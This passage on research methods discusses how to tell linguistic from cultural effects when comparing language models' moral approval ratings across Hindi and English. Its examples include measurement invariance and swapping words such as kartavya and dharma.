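Linguistic relativity supports this objection. This hypothesis, associated with the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, holds that the structure of a language influences how its speakers perceive and think about the world. Zhong and colleagues cite it as a reason not to test models only in English. The objection holds if having a common word for a duty makes the duty easier to notice and harder to dismiss, even if the extreme version of the hypothesis, that language determines thought, is false.

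The argument may be stronger for language models than for people. A child learns some norms partly without words, by being scolded or by watching how adults treat a grandparent. A model trained on text learns Hindi and Hindi norms from the same sentences, so it has no separate experience of the culture that an experimenter could hold fixed.

Cross-cultural survey research faces the same difficulty. Before comparing groups, psychologists require "measurement invariance", which means that a questionnaire must measure the same thing in each group. Li and colleagues split authority into two categories for this reason. Their authority ratings had shown an odd pattern across the two sets of dilemmas, and Confucian ethics distinguishes *xiào*, filial piety, from *zhōng*, loyalty to institutions.

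If the objection is right, the 4 points attributed to changed wording in the worked example are wrongly treated as an error to remove. Approval may have fallen because the Hindi items used a harsher word, and Hindi speakers may use that word because they judge the act more harshly. The 4 points would then be cultural, and a perfect translation would preserve them.

A researcher can measure how a model's approval changes when the translator changes, when the model reads the Hindi prompt translated into English, or when the prompt names India. These measurements are possible even though no experiment can divide a model's answer into a purely linguistic part and a purely cultural part. Developers need the results because better translations won't close a gap that persists under every translator.

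Researchers can also vary the moral vocabulary within one language. A Hindi translator could render a son's duty to his parents as *kartavya*, a fairly plain word for duty, or as *dharma*, which also has religious meaning. If native speakers accept both versions, the difference between the model's answers measures the effect of the word. Researchers can then put *dharma* into the English item. If it changes the answers there too, the effect comes from the concept and can carry over between languages. If it changes them only in Hindi, the effect depends on something about the Hindi context. Whether to call either result "linguistic" or "cultural" is mostly a matter of terminology.

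For some items, native speakers may reject every version that leaves out the loaded word, because it would no longer describe the situation properly. The study can measure how much approval differs on those items, but it can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the values behind it.
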